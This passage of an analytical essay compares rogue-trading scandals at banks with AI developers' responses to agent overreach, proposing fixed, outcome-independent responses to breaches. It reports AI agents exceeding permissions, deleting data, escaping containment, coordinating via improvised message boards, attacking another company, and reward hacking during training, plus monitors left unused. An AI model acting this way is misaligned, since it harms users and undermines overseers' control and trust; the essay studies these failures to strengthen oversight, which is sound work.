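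The testers' declining vigilance is just as hard to interpret. After 50 harmless requests, a person has learned that the agent is usually right but is also bored, and Anthropic's study cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of boredom.

### What developers have tolerated

The evidence about users does not directly apply to the companies that build the agents, because those companies see far more incidents than any one user and decide what a model can do before anyone else uses it.

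Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, accused companies of normalizing deviance in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his central argument that companies treat unreliable model output as if it were safe and gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger was mainly worried about attackers who plant instructions where a model will read them, not about agents that overreach to help their users, but his account of how people become less careful could apply to both. He argues from Vaughan's concept, and the quoted passage contains no measurements of what companies did before and after a run of good luck.

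Researchers who interviewed 35 industry developers of AI agents found that the developers dealt with product and business risks before risks to society, such as lost jobs. The developers lacked mature ways to control their agents, so they often had to limit the agents' autonomy or give them simpler goals, which made the products less useful. That loss of usefulness gives developers a motive to tolerate overreach. But an agent that deletes a customer's data is also a business risk, so the same priorities could lead a developer to fix the problem quickly.

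In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it knew, and disclosed, that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi criticized the model's "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" and added that Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI, also found the results concerning.

Whether this was toleration depends on what OpenAI's rules required. The risk levels OpenAI assigned to the model concern dangerous capabilities, such as skill in hacking or biology, not how often it exceeds its instructions. Without a limit on how often it does so, an increase breaks no rule. OpenAI told users to supervise the model's work, especially on long tasks, and made reducing the behaviour a major focus of its research. These measures were weaker than holding the model back, but people don't usually respond this way to something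 they have come to regard as normal.

Anthropic's response to its users' habits can be read either way. After finding that people approved nearly everything, it announced in August 2026 that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, far more than the testers did. In an earlier trial on 52 real overeager actions, it missed about nine (17%). In most of these misses, it flagged the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said or approved earlier.

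Building such a check suggests that Anthropic still cares about overreach, but the company also profits when its agents work without interruption. It reported that business customers who used the new mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though it did not claim to have assigned customers to the mode at random. Anthropic also ran or commissioned most of the safety research. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves, which would include the website launch.

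People who have left the companies are harsher. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) from Digital Market Reports.

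Robinson is worth listening to because his job placed him well to know what the company had learned about its models. But his complaint was about culture, and he did not identify an act of overreach that a manager knew about and tolerated.

### When developers stopped

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

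OpenAI also tightened its containment. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release.

Pausing the most important work in the company is expensive, so the pause is better evidence than a promise. But it came more than two months after agents in an OpenAI experiment had attacked another company, so OpenAI was under outside pressure to act, in addition to having its own rules. The internet access also brought OpenAI no obvious benefit. The pause shows that OpenAI will respond to a serious escape, but not how it would respond if an agent exceeded its authority and produced something valuable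 by doing so.

The fall in Anthropic's sandbox figure from 39% to 3.1% between models also counts against the idea that developers have grown used to overreach. Such a drop would be surprising if nobody at the company had been trying to bring the figure down. Nor did Anthropic excuse overreach simply because the agent meant well. One model, asked to end one researcher's test, shut down similar tests belonging to everyone else, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic described that model as "reckless" in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published in April 2026.

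The evidence of laxity is therefore better for users than for developers, and none of it establishes that success caused anyone to tolerate overreach. Vaid did show that acceptance causes more cheating, but the cheating was by agents, and the acceptance was an automatic label. To test whether success makes people more tolerant, an experiment would have to vary the result and keep the overreach the same. Half of a group of developers could read a log in which the agent borrows the administrator's credential and the website goes live on time. The other half would read the same log, except that in the last line the launch fails for an unrelated reason. If the first half were less likely to restrict the agent afterwards, the good result would be the only possible cause.

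## Does the trading-floor pattern carry over to AI developers?

Developers might excuse overreach that gets the job done because their position resembles that of the bank managers in the trading scandals. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Supervisors see results more clearly than risks.
2. Most breaches end well.
3. Each breach that a supervisor accepts makes the next one easier to accept.
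4. AI developers supervise agents under the same conditions.
5. Developers will therefore tend to tolerate overreach that delivers results.

An argument by analogy infers a further similarity between two things from their known similarities, which can make the conclusion plausible but cannot guarantee it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). In one of the entry's examples, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. The similarities were real, but they were not enough to make a planet habitable. Likewise, the trading-floor pattern carries over to AI developers only if they resemble bank managers in whatever made the managers tolerate breaches, and that cause is uncertain even at the banks. UBS managers praised a breach that had just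 made money, while JPMorgan's managers tolerated breaches on a portfolio that was losing money.

### Seeing the result but not the route

Tests of AI agents support the first premise. *BABA-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents act on behalf of patients. In 921 of 1,974 runs, the agents achieved everything the task required. In 254 of those 921 runs (28%), they also broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission they needed. A supervisor who checked only the outcome would count all 921 as successes.

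Agents broke a rule in 11% of their successful runs in the easiest setting and 45% in the hardest, so the successes most likely to impress a supervisor were also the most likely to involve a violation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study that found a similar rate among web agents managing code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed.

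People who supervise AI agents at work also seem to check what the agents produce more carefully than what they do along the way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking at it closely. Among the less careful reviewers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The respondents estimated their own habits, and they were customers of AI companies, not the people who build the models.

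Unlike Kerviel's managers, who saw false trades, developers can log everything an agent does. But only 41 of the 203 respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A log is also harder to use than a limit report, which puts a $140 million position next to a $100 million limit. A log may contain thousands of commands, with nothing to mark the one the agent had no permission to run.

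Software can search the logs for overreach, but only if the developer runs it. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them during the July 2026 security tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. A developer with full logs therefore has less excuse for not knowing about overreach, but can still miss it if nobody checks them.

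### Whether most overreach ends well

Nobody knows what share of overreach does damage, and nobody can work it out from lists of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records. Of the 202 that come from real use or that it classes as safety failures, 179 describe an outcome that occurred. Of the 285 that come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, only five do. The overall share of harmful incidents therefore depends mostly on how many records of each kind the registry includes.

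Such lists also miss cases that go unreported. If an agent borrows a credential and the website goes live on time, people may see nothing to report. The second premise is probably true for this reason, but the evidence for it is mostly an absence of complaints. In the essay that Willison quotes, Rehberger warns that organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security.

The premise that overreach is harmless is more likely to mislead customers than the companies that build the models. Suppose that one act of overreach in 500 does serious damage. A customer whose agents overreach five times a year has a 99% chance of getting through the year without serious damage, and its managers may conclude that overreach is harmless. If the same model overreaches 1,000 times a day across all its customers, it will do serious damage about twice a day. A developer that collects reports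 from its customers would learn the true rate within weeks, because it would have more evidence about the model than any bank ever had about a single trader.

The bigger sample helps less when every copy of a model has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that 79% of the software developers they surveyed used Claude Code. If a change in a common piece of software led one model to delete the wrong files, the model could do so at thousands of companies in the same week, after years without a problem at any of them. The AI developer's record would then be as misleading as that of a trader who sells options in a calm market.

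### From one accepted breach to the next

Vaughan's account of the O-rings is still the best evidence that accepting one departure makes the next easier to accept, but there is also some experimental support. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes four experiments in which David Welsh and three colleagues found that people who got away with minor cheating could more easily justify worse cheating later. Those people were excusing themselves, though. A supervisor who excuses someone else has less need to feel innocent, so the effect may be weaker for supervisors.

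More surprisingly, in the survey of software developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Perhaps they had learned that such incidents usually pass without consequences. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But they did not adjust for how much freedom people gave their agents, and someone who gives an agent more freedom may also see more go wrong. A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether anyone became less careful.

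The best-documented case at an AI developer occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a shared software service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then restarted its security tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board, and some later attacked Hugging Face.

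The decision of 27 June comes close to toleration. The staff knew what the agents were doing and let it continue, though it is unclear whether OpenAI's rules required them to stop it. The company has since begun writing clearer rules about who must respond and who can halt a run, which suggests the old rules left room for doubt. There was also some structural secrecy, because the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

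The rest of the sequence fits the third premise badly. OpenAI's responses became stricter as the damage grew, but they should have become milder if each acceptance had made the next one easier. By 25 July the company had locked away the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stopped all training and use of the model. The agents' attack on Hugging Face also did nothing to improve their test scores, so there was no good result that might have excused it.

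### How a developer's position differs from a bank manager's

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a developer can retrain a model and replace every copy of it, or withdraw it altogether, while a bank can dismiss a trader but cannot change his character. OpenAI was willing to accept some disruption to do this. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described significant costs and delays to its research.

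However, that model was internal and had no customers. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on would cost far more. The developer would then be in a position similar to JPMorgan's in early 2012, when managers kept a dangerous portfolio partly because getting out of it was so expensive.

Developers can also put an agent through the same temptation thousands of times before releasing it, which no bank could have done with Nick Leeson. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems during the same security exercise. Giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of break-ins more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that good behaviour in one setting is poor evidence of how a model will behave in another. The results are even harder to interpret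 when models suspect they are being tested.

An AI agent has no bonus to protect and no friends on the desk, which removes some of a trader's reasons for hiding a breach and some of a manager's reasons for overlooking one. But the argument is about supervisors, who still have interests of their own. At NAB, Gary Dillon received a large bonus while he was approving breaches. People at an AI company may likewise own shares in it or want their product to succeed.

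Training can also act like a bonus. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI found that this had sometimes rewarded overreach. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The page had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack.

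Nobody at OpenAI tolerated these acts, because nobody knew about them at the time, but the model still learned, as a tolerated trader does, that breaking the rules is rewarded. It is as if a bank's payroll system raised a trader's bonus after every profitable breach, before any manager had heard of it. The company now plans to score more tasks on how the agent completed them as well as on whether it did. It admits that acceptable shortcuts are hard to separate from violations in training, because people often want an agent to find a clever shortcut.

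In other cases too, it is hard to tell how far an agent has exceeded its permissions, because few permissions are numerical. A trader with a $140 million position and a $100 million limit is 40% over. There is no comparable figure for an agent that reads a private message it did not need, so it is hard to notice when the excess grows from one month to the next. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes the difficulty for users as "semantic, not numerical", since they have to judge consequences such as publishing or deleting something.

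Users may also like an agent that does more than they asked. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Of the 34 who had to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Another group first wrote standing rules for the assistant. They mostly told it to ask each time, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about.

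Yan counts these actions as overreach, but a user who agrees beforehand to a call to the airport has authorized it, so the call breaches no limit. The experiment shows instead that an agent that never goes beyond its instructions may disappoint customers, which gives developers a commercial reason not to build one. Professional users seem less tolerant. About half of the software developers in the survey said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked it to.

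### Two agents, one forbidden step

Suppose two companies use the same AI model. Each asks its agent to finish a software release by morning and forbids it to touch the shared storage server. During the night the server fills up and the release stalls. Both agents log in to the server anyway and delete the oldest folder without looking inside. The first company loses some old test files, and its release goes out on time and saves the project, but the second loses the only copy of its customer database.

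Philosophers call this resultant luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that two people can have the same intentions and plans but get very different results. The supervisors don't have to settle the old and difficult question of whether the unlucky one deserves more blame, because they only have to decide what the agent may do next. Both agents are copies of one model and behaved identically, so the first is as likely as the second to delete something valuable in the future.

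A consistent supervisor would therefore treat the two agents alike. He might cut off their access to the server, find out why they ignored the ban, and test whether the model does it again. The second company also has to recover its data and tell its customers, but those duties come from the damage and don't affect how much to trust the agent.

Unlike the first company, the second has learned that an old folder can hold the only copy of something important, so its alarm is reasonable. The first company could learn the same thing by checking what else was on its server, but it is less likely to look because nothing went wrong. If the first agent had checked the folder before deleting it, the two agents would not have done the same thing, and a milder response might be fair.

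A supervisor can be consistent and still choose how strict to be. He could decide that meeting the deadline was worth the risk and take no action against either agent, but he should then be willing to defend that decision to the customers whose records were lost.

The ban on the server may have been left over from an old project and no longer served a purpose. Both companies should then lift it for future work, just as a bank should raise a limit that is too tight. They should still want to know why the agent did not ask first, since it had no way of knowing that the rule was pointless.

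Or perhaps nobody mentioned the server, and the agents had full access to it. In *Two Escapes, One Problem*, ctoadvisor describes a real case of this kind. He gave an agent access to his cloud account to set up some lab work, and while cleaning up afterwards it deleted an unrelated storage bucket. Nothing important was lost, and he blamed himself for giving the agent rights it should never have had.

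He was right to fix the access, but the agent had still gone beyond its task of removing the lab's own resources. Another customer might make the same mistake with a bucket that matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, separately records whether an agent acted on the intended target, acted on a wrong one, and did more than the job required. It also treats declining to guess as often the safe choice when instructions are vague and a mistake could do a lot of damage. The people who wrote a bad permission therefore bear some of the responsibility, but this is true at both companies, whatever was in the folder.

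### Barkett and colleagues on AI laboratories

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that organizations that build AI may be prone to drift towards failure however capable their models become. They name four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters. Two of them, production pressure and structural secrecy, are familiar from Vaughan's account of NASA. The other two are false assurance from prior success, where people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, and the erosion of independent oversight as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

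The cases are Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. At Three Mile Island, operators had long handled small faults with informal workarounds, until daily practice was far from the written procedures. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally meant it to act only in rare, steep climbs, then widened its authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

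Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at today's AI companies. The companies are competing with one another, and so are the United States and China. The companies treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence that a model is safe. Their safety teams may find problems but lack the power to delay a release, and the companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

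Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limits. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. The full evidence exists only after a disaster. Until then, resignations by safety researchers and changes to safety policies fit normalization, but also companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can inspect an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies also know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. OpenAI, for example, published a long account of its own failures less than six weeks after discovering its agents' part in the July attack. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, but concede that this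 is easier to assert than to verify.

Their cases only partly support the narrower claim about overreach that delivers results. Challenger is good evidence for the second and third premises, because engineers treated each safe return as a reason to accept the next flight. But NASA gained nothing from the damaged O-rings, and no supervisor in any of the three cases excused someone for exceeding their authority because it had brought good results.

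The 737 MAX is the closest case, since it involved an automated system, MCAS, whose authority grew in steps. Boeing itself granted that authority, much as JPMorgan's managers raised a limit to fit a position. The case therefore suggests that developers and their customers may be less likely to ignore overreach than to widen an agent's permissions until the same act is allowed. That would be harder to detect, because the number of recorded breaches would fall.

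### Evidence that would count against the analogy

As at a bank, the most direct test would use the developer's own records to compare how it responded when its agents' overreach ended well and when it ended badly. Someone who did not know the results could grade each act by the damage it might have done. Suppose 100 acts with the same grade ended well and 100 ended badly. If the developer restricted its agents after 70 of each, good results had not made it more tolerant, and the trading-floor pattern did not carry over to that company. If it restricted them after only 20 of the good results but 70 of the bad ones, the pattern did carry over.

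The same records could test the third premise. If a developer responds to the tenth harmless case of one kind as firmly as it did to the first, accepting such cases has not become easier. The comparison would have to include cases that stopped counting as overreach because someone had widened the agent's permissions.

Companies rarely publish such records, so outsiders may have to rely on published safety policies. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions. A company that is learning should change its policy after new information about safety emerges, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen its rules after competitors act. Repeated tightening after harmless incidents, even while rivals released stronger models, would be good evidence against the analogy. The timing will sometimes be ambiguous, because a rival's new model can also provide new information about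 safety.

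## Responding to a breach whatever its result

A bank can avoid treating profitable breaches more leniently by deciding how it will respond to a breach before anyone knows whether it made money. An AI developer can do the same for overreach by an AI system. Regulators have been asking banks for much of this since 2004, but banks have found it harder to put into practice than to agree to. UBS had reviewed its defences against rogue trading twice in the three years before Adoboli lost it $2.3 billion.

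### What the principle requires

Suppose a bank requires a desk that buys its way over a limit to be back under it by the next day's close. The trader must explain the purchase in writing, and someone outside the desk must check the explanation against the trade records. The same steps follow whether the breach made or lost $6 million. They are mild, but because the bank set them in advance, nobody has to decide, while the desk is celebrating, whether the breach deserves a response.

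The response can still depend on what the trader knew and did, such as how far over the limit he went, whether he asked first and whether he recorded the trade honestly. A large loss also creates other duties, such as telling shareholders. Regulators give some weight to the result too. When the FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, it treated the failings as serious partly because the size of the loss had put market confidence at risk. If the trader had been luckier, UBS might have received a smaller fine, or none, for the same poor supervision.

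Whoever responds to a breach should gain nothing from the desk's profit, which rules out a supervisor like Gary Dillon at NAB, whose own bonus was A$500,000. Career ambitions can also create a conflict of interest. According to the FSA, some of UBS's middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which may have made them side with the people they were supposed to check. In *Unauthorised trading* (2011), guidance issued three months after the UBS loss, the Swiss regulator FINMA tells banks to regulate such moves between offices.

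The bank also has to count breaches, including those that made money and those a manager approved afterwards. One small excess may deserve only a phone call, but a hundred of them mean that the limit is wrong or that the trader is ignoring it. The bank must then act on the count, as NAB failed to do with its 800 breaches. A rule might send a desk's third breach in three months to a risk committee, which would have to cut the position or set a new limit it was prepared to enforce.

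Finally, the trader should get no bonus credit for unauthorized gains. Suppose a trader with a $100 million limit earns 10% of any profit and pays nothing towards losses. Prices are equally likely to rise or fall by 3%. At the limit, he has an even chance of a $300,000 bonus, worth $150,000 on average. Holding $200 million instead doubles that average to $300,000.

When a trader makes a profit with twice his permitted position, the bank could refuse to pay him a bonus on the half that came from the excess. He would still gain on average by breaching unless the bank caught him every time, because being caught would leave him no worse off than if he had obeyed the limit. If the bank instead withheld his bonus on the whole profit, breaching would cost him money on average once the bank caught more than half of his profitable breaches. Neither penalty would affect him if the bank investigated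 only losing breaches, because he earns no bonus on a loss anyway.

### NAB's promise and the regulator's demands

In March 2004, when NAB released PwC's findings, its new chief executive, John Stewart, promised "a zero-tolerance policy towards unauthorised limit breaches" (*NAB publishes report on options losses*). This promise covered only unauthorised breaches, so a manager like Dillon, who had approved the breaches that reached him, could have gone on approving them and claimed to be following the policy.

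According to National Australia Bank's *Annual financial report 2004* (2004), APRA told the bank to specify both hard limits and soft trigger levels, and to define a response to every breach of either. The board itself had to approve all market risk limits in the Markets division. It also had to review incentives so that pay encouraged proper regard for risk, and to support staff who reported wrongdoing. APRA made the finance division responsible for questioning discrepancies in reported profits.

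National Australia Bank reviewed its VaR limits, reduced its exposure to risk and added "quality gates", or minimum standards of compliance and behaviour, to staff appraisals. If managers apply the gates as written, a trader who fails one can't make up for it by earning more, as he could if compliance were only one score among several.

These changes were slow and expensive. APRA also stopped NAB from using its own model to calculate the capital it needed for market risk, which forced the bank to hold about A$450 million more capital (Thomson and Jain, 2006, *Corporate Governance Failure And Its Impact On National Australia Bank's Performance*). The options desk stayed shut until May 2005, and APRA closed the last of the 81 remedial actions it had set only in December 2006 (Tyson-Chan, 2006, *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed*).

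### Guidance after Société Générale

In the weeks after Société Générale announced Kerviel's loss, supervisors from the FSA spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. On 11 March 2008 the regulator published issue 25 of its newsletter, *Market Watch*, which suggested topics for banks to examine when reviewing their controls, including front-office culture, traders' mandates and limits, and whether control staff challenged traders.

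Mondaq's *Rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls* recommends that banks check whether they properly analyzed large first-day profits as well as losses, and cancelled or amended trades that had a big effect on profit. It also recommends encouraging traders to take two weeks' holiday at a time. A trader who is away that long cannot easily keep replacing false entries before someone checks them.

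Issue 29 followed on 30 October 2008. According to Katten's *London Update* (2008), it covered limits again, as well as trades at off-market rates and how banks explain the sources of profits and losses. The regulator had found that banks were improving their controls but that gaps remained (*FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*).

European bank supervisors issued 17 principles in October 2010, ten on internal controls, five on governance and two on internal reporting, according to CEBS's *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*. Among the main requirements, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010), banks must set and enforce a limit on how much each trader can buy and sell, and their systems must warn of breaches.

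Regulators also addressed pay. Within about a week of the Société Générale announcement, the British regulator warned that bonus policies "can work against the systems and controls" meant to restrain traders (*FSA 2008 outlook focuses on SocGen bonus lessons*). In 2011, FINMA wanted banks to use measures of how well controls worked when assessing staff, desks and business units and setting their pay. It also told banks to analyze large individual profits as well as losses, and to have an independent unit continuously check that traders kept to their mandates.

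FINMA comes closest to the principle when it says that a serious violation of the rules must lead to disciplinary action, and it makes no exception for violations that earn money. But a bank has to decide which violations are serious, and a manager pleased with a result may sincerely think the breach behind it was minor. A bank can avoid this by grading breaches in advance, for example by treating any deliberate purchase that takes a desk 50% over its limit as serious.

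### How UBS studied the scandal and still failed

Kerviel's loss prompted UBS's operational risk staff to begin a detailed review in July 2008, using the advice in *Market Watch* 25. They accepted that no bank could prevent all unauthorized trading, but found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit for long. They did identify three weaknesses and suggested a separate review of the ETF business. Adoboli began concealing trades in December 2008. In December 2010, a follow-up review concluded that all four points were settled. The table, based on the FSA's account, compares those conclusions with what happened in 2011.

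| Finding in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | What happened in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | A new computer system had made this easier | The system produced no such reports on futures until 26 August, and then sent them only to the traders |
| Supervisors lacked useful information | Reporting had improved, partly because of the new system | Reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades went to the desk's previous supervisor |
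| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with this | Operations staff helped traders clear mismatches and accepted their explanations |
| The ETF business was complex and might need its own review | No review was needed, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk | The ETF desk lost $2.3 billion |

The follow-up seems to have checked whether UBS had acted on each weakness, not whether the action had worked. Internal auditors had come close to the problem in June 2010, when they found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. But they graded the issue as medium risk, so it never reached the board's committees, and the bank's procedures let them close such issues on documentary evidence without testing the fix. In July 2011 they raised a more serious concern about whether the system was receiving all the data it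 needed, and set a deadline of 31 December. The bank discovered the loss in September, before that deadline.

The regulator, the FSA, missed the problem too. It had seen the 2008 findings and was satisfied with UBS's plans to fix the weaknesses. In 2009 it had fined the bank £8 million for poor supervision in its London wealth management business, and it later said that UBS should have considered whether other parts of the branch had the same faults.

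In its guidance, FINMA suggests a better check, in which banks deliberately enter fictitious trades to see whether their controls catch them. It says that testing once a year is not enough. At UBS, someone could have entered and cancelled a futures trade in early 2011 and found within a day that no supervisor had received an alert. FINMA also recommends temporary extra controls during a reorganization, which is when UBS's reports stopped reaching supervisors.

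None of the four findings from 2008 concerned managers who knew about a breach and let it pass. UBS was looking for traders whose activity it could not see, and better software would have helped find them. But the four breaches of June and July 2011 were already in its managers' emails, so the bank only needed to respond to them.

These cases provide only weak evidence on whether the reforms work. NAB's 81 completed actions show that it satisfied its regulator, and the UBS case shows that a bank can complete a similar list while the controls listed are broken. A better study would compare how managers treated profitable and losing breaches before and after a bank set its responses in advance, and would preferably include banks that had not. Until someone does that study, the argument for setting responses in advance depends mostly on reasoning about incentives.

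### Hidden breaches and honest reports

One objection is that traders will hide their breaches if they expect to be punished for every one. Kerviel hid his overnight positions from a manager who had reprimanded him for one. A bank that punished every breach severely might have more breaches, with fewer of them reported.

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine favor an approach called just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still face discipline for recklessness, deliberate violations and concealment. In the United States, for example, a pilot who accidentally breaks a flight rule and reports it within ten days to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme does not protect deliberate violations or crimes. It also excludes accidents, so a pilot's protection still depends partly on luck.

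In a just culture, a bank would not penalize a trader who reports that rising prices have pushed him over his limit. A trader who knowingly buys too much and says so the same day is a harder case. The bank should still make him cut the position, deny him the bonus and count the breach, but it should treat him far more leniently than a trader who enters a false trade. When Adoboli disclosed a $200 million position in an email on 23 June 2011, a manager could have replied by thanking him for reporting it and ordering him back under the limit, without congratulating him on the $6 million profit.

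The penalty for a hidden breach has to be much larger than the penalty for a reported one, because a trader who hides a breach may get away with it. Suppose dismissal would cost him $1 million in future pay and the bank catches one hidden breach in ten. Hiding a breach then costs him $100,000 on average, so if he cares only about money, he will report it only if that costs him less. A bank that is better at finding false trades can impose a larger penalty on reported breaches without driving traders to hide them. If it catches one hidden breach in two, that penalty can be nearly $500,000.

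A just culture cannot do much for a trader who is already hiding a loss big enough to end his career, since he has little to lose by continuing. It has to work while the sums are still small, and it has to protect colleagues such as John Hughes, who kept quiet about Adoboli after his first report soured their relationship.

### Loose limits and too many alerts

Strict enforcement also gives business heads a reason to press for very high limits, so a desk should not set its own limits. At NAB, APRA gave that decision to the board. A risk committee can also look for loose limits. If a desk has never used more than a third of its limit in a normal year, the limit is probably too loose to matter.

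More evidence supports the worry about trivial alerts. UBS's supervisory system generated a great many alerts, and operations staff could flag important ones for a supervisor but apparently never did. The FSA also found that junior staff had come to expect many mismatches from Adoboli's desk, so they did not investigate them or report them to managers. This is very close to the normalization of deviance, and the volume of mismatches helped cause it.

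FINMA recommends using software to pick out trades that deserve a close look, such as those with unusual prices or delayed settlement and those cancelled, amended or entered late. The defined response to a breach can also be small. If a price rise takes a desk 1% over its limit, the rules might require only a note in the log and a check the next morning. Every breach would still get a response, and staff would have time for the serious ones.

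Barkett and colleagues argue that normalization works through people who follow the rules, so adding more rules is unlikely to be enough. A fixed response can become a ritual in which the trader writes the usual explanation and the risk officer accepts it, much as Dillon signed his approvals. Counting repeated breaches is the best protection against this, because after enough of them the decision passes from the people who have grown used to signing to someone else.

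### The same rules for AI agents

An agent's limits are its stated permissions. In the earlier website launch example, the software team could list which credentials the agent may use and which servers it may change, and tell it to stop and ask if it needs more. The team can make some of these hard limits by setting up the server to reject every other credential. A good result cannot influence such a block, because the block acts before there is a result. Anthropic's automated check on its coding agent has the same advantage.

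The developer should also record overreach when the task succeeds, and count it by type. This requires searching the logs of successful runs, which nobody otherwise has an obvious reason to open. If monitors flagged 1,000 actions a day and each took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 83 hours a day, or about ten people's full-time work. The developer would do better to review all the actions that could have done the most damage, regardless of the outcome, and a random sample of the rest.

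Withholding training rewards from an AI agent that oversteps its permissions is like withholding bonus credit from a trader who breaches a limit, and the arithmetic is similar. Suppose an agent in training scores 1 for putting a website online and 0 for reporting that it cannot. If it uses the administrator's credential without permission, the site always goes live, but the developer catches 90% of these breaches and scores them 0. The other 10% score 1, so using the credential still earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0 for an honest report.

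The developer could fix this by scoring a caught violation at −1, which lowers the average score for borrowing to −0.8. Or it could give the honest report a score such as 0.2, which applies the principle of a "just culture" to scoring. But an agent with less than a 20% chance of finishing a difficult task properly would then score better by giving up. Penalties, meanwhile, may teach a model which violations the developer fails to catch instead of teaching it to respect its permissions, much as Kerviel learned what to hide.

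The people who review overreach should not work for the team whose product benefits from it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to managers who are insulated from release deadlines, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to overrule a decision to delay. They want companies to document safety objections and answer them in writing. They also want outside evaluators who are not funded by the companies they assess and whose access does not depend on a developer's cooperation. A company should treat earlier trouble-free releases as "precedent rather than proof", and produce new evidence of safety for each more capable model.

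AI companies already do some of this. OpenAI grades its agents' misbehaviour regardless of whether the task succeeded. It also plans to score more training tasks on how the agent completed them, and has begun writing clearer rules on who must respond to an incident. Anthropic logs cases in which its agents overreached. But neither company is known to have committed in advance to a particular response, such as restricting a model, once overreach passes a stated rate, although OpenAI paused training after an escape in September 2026.

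### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

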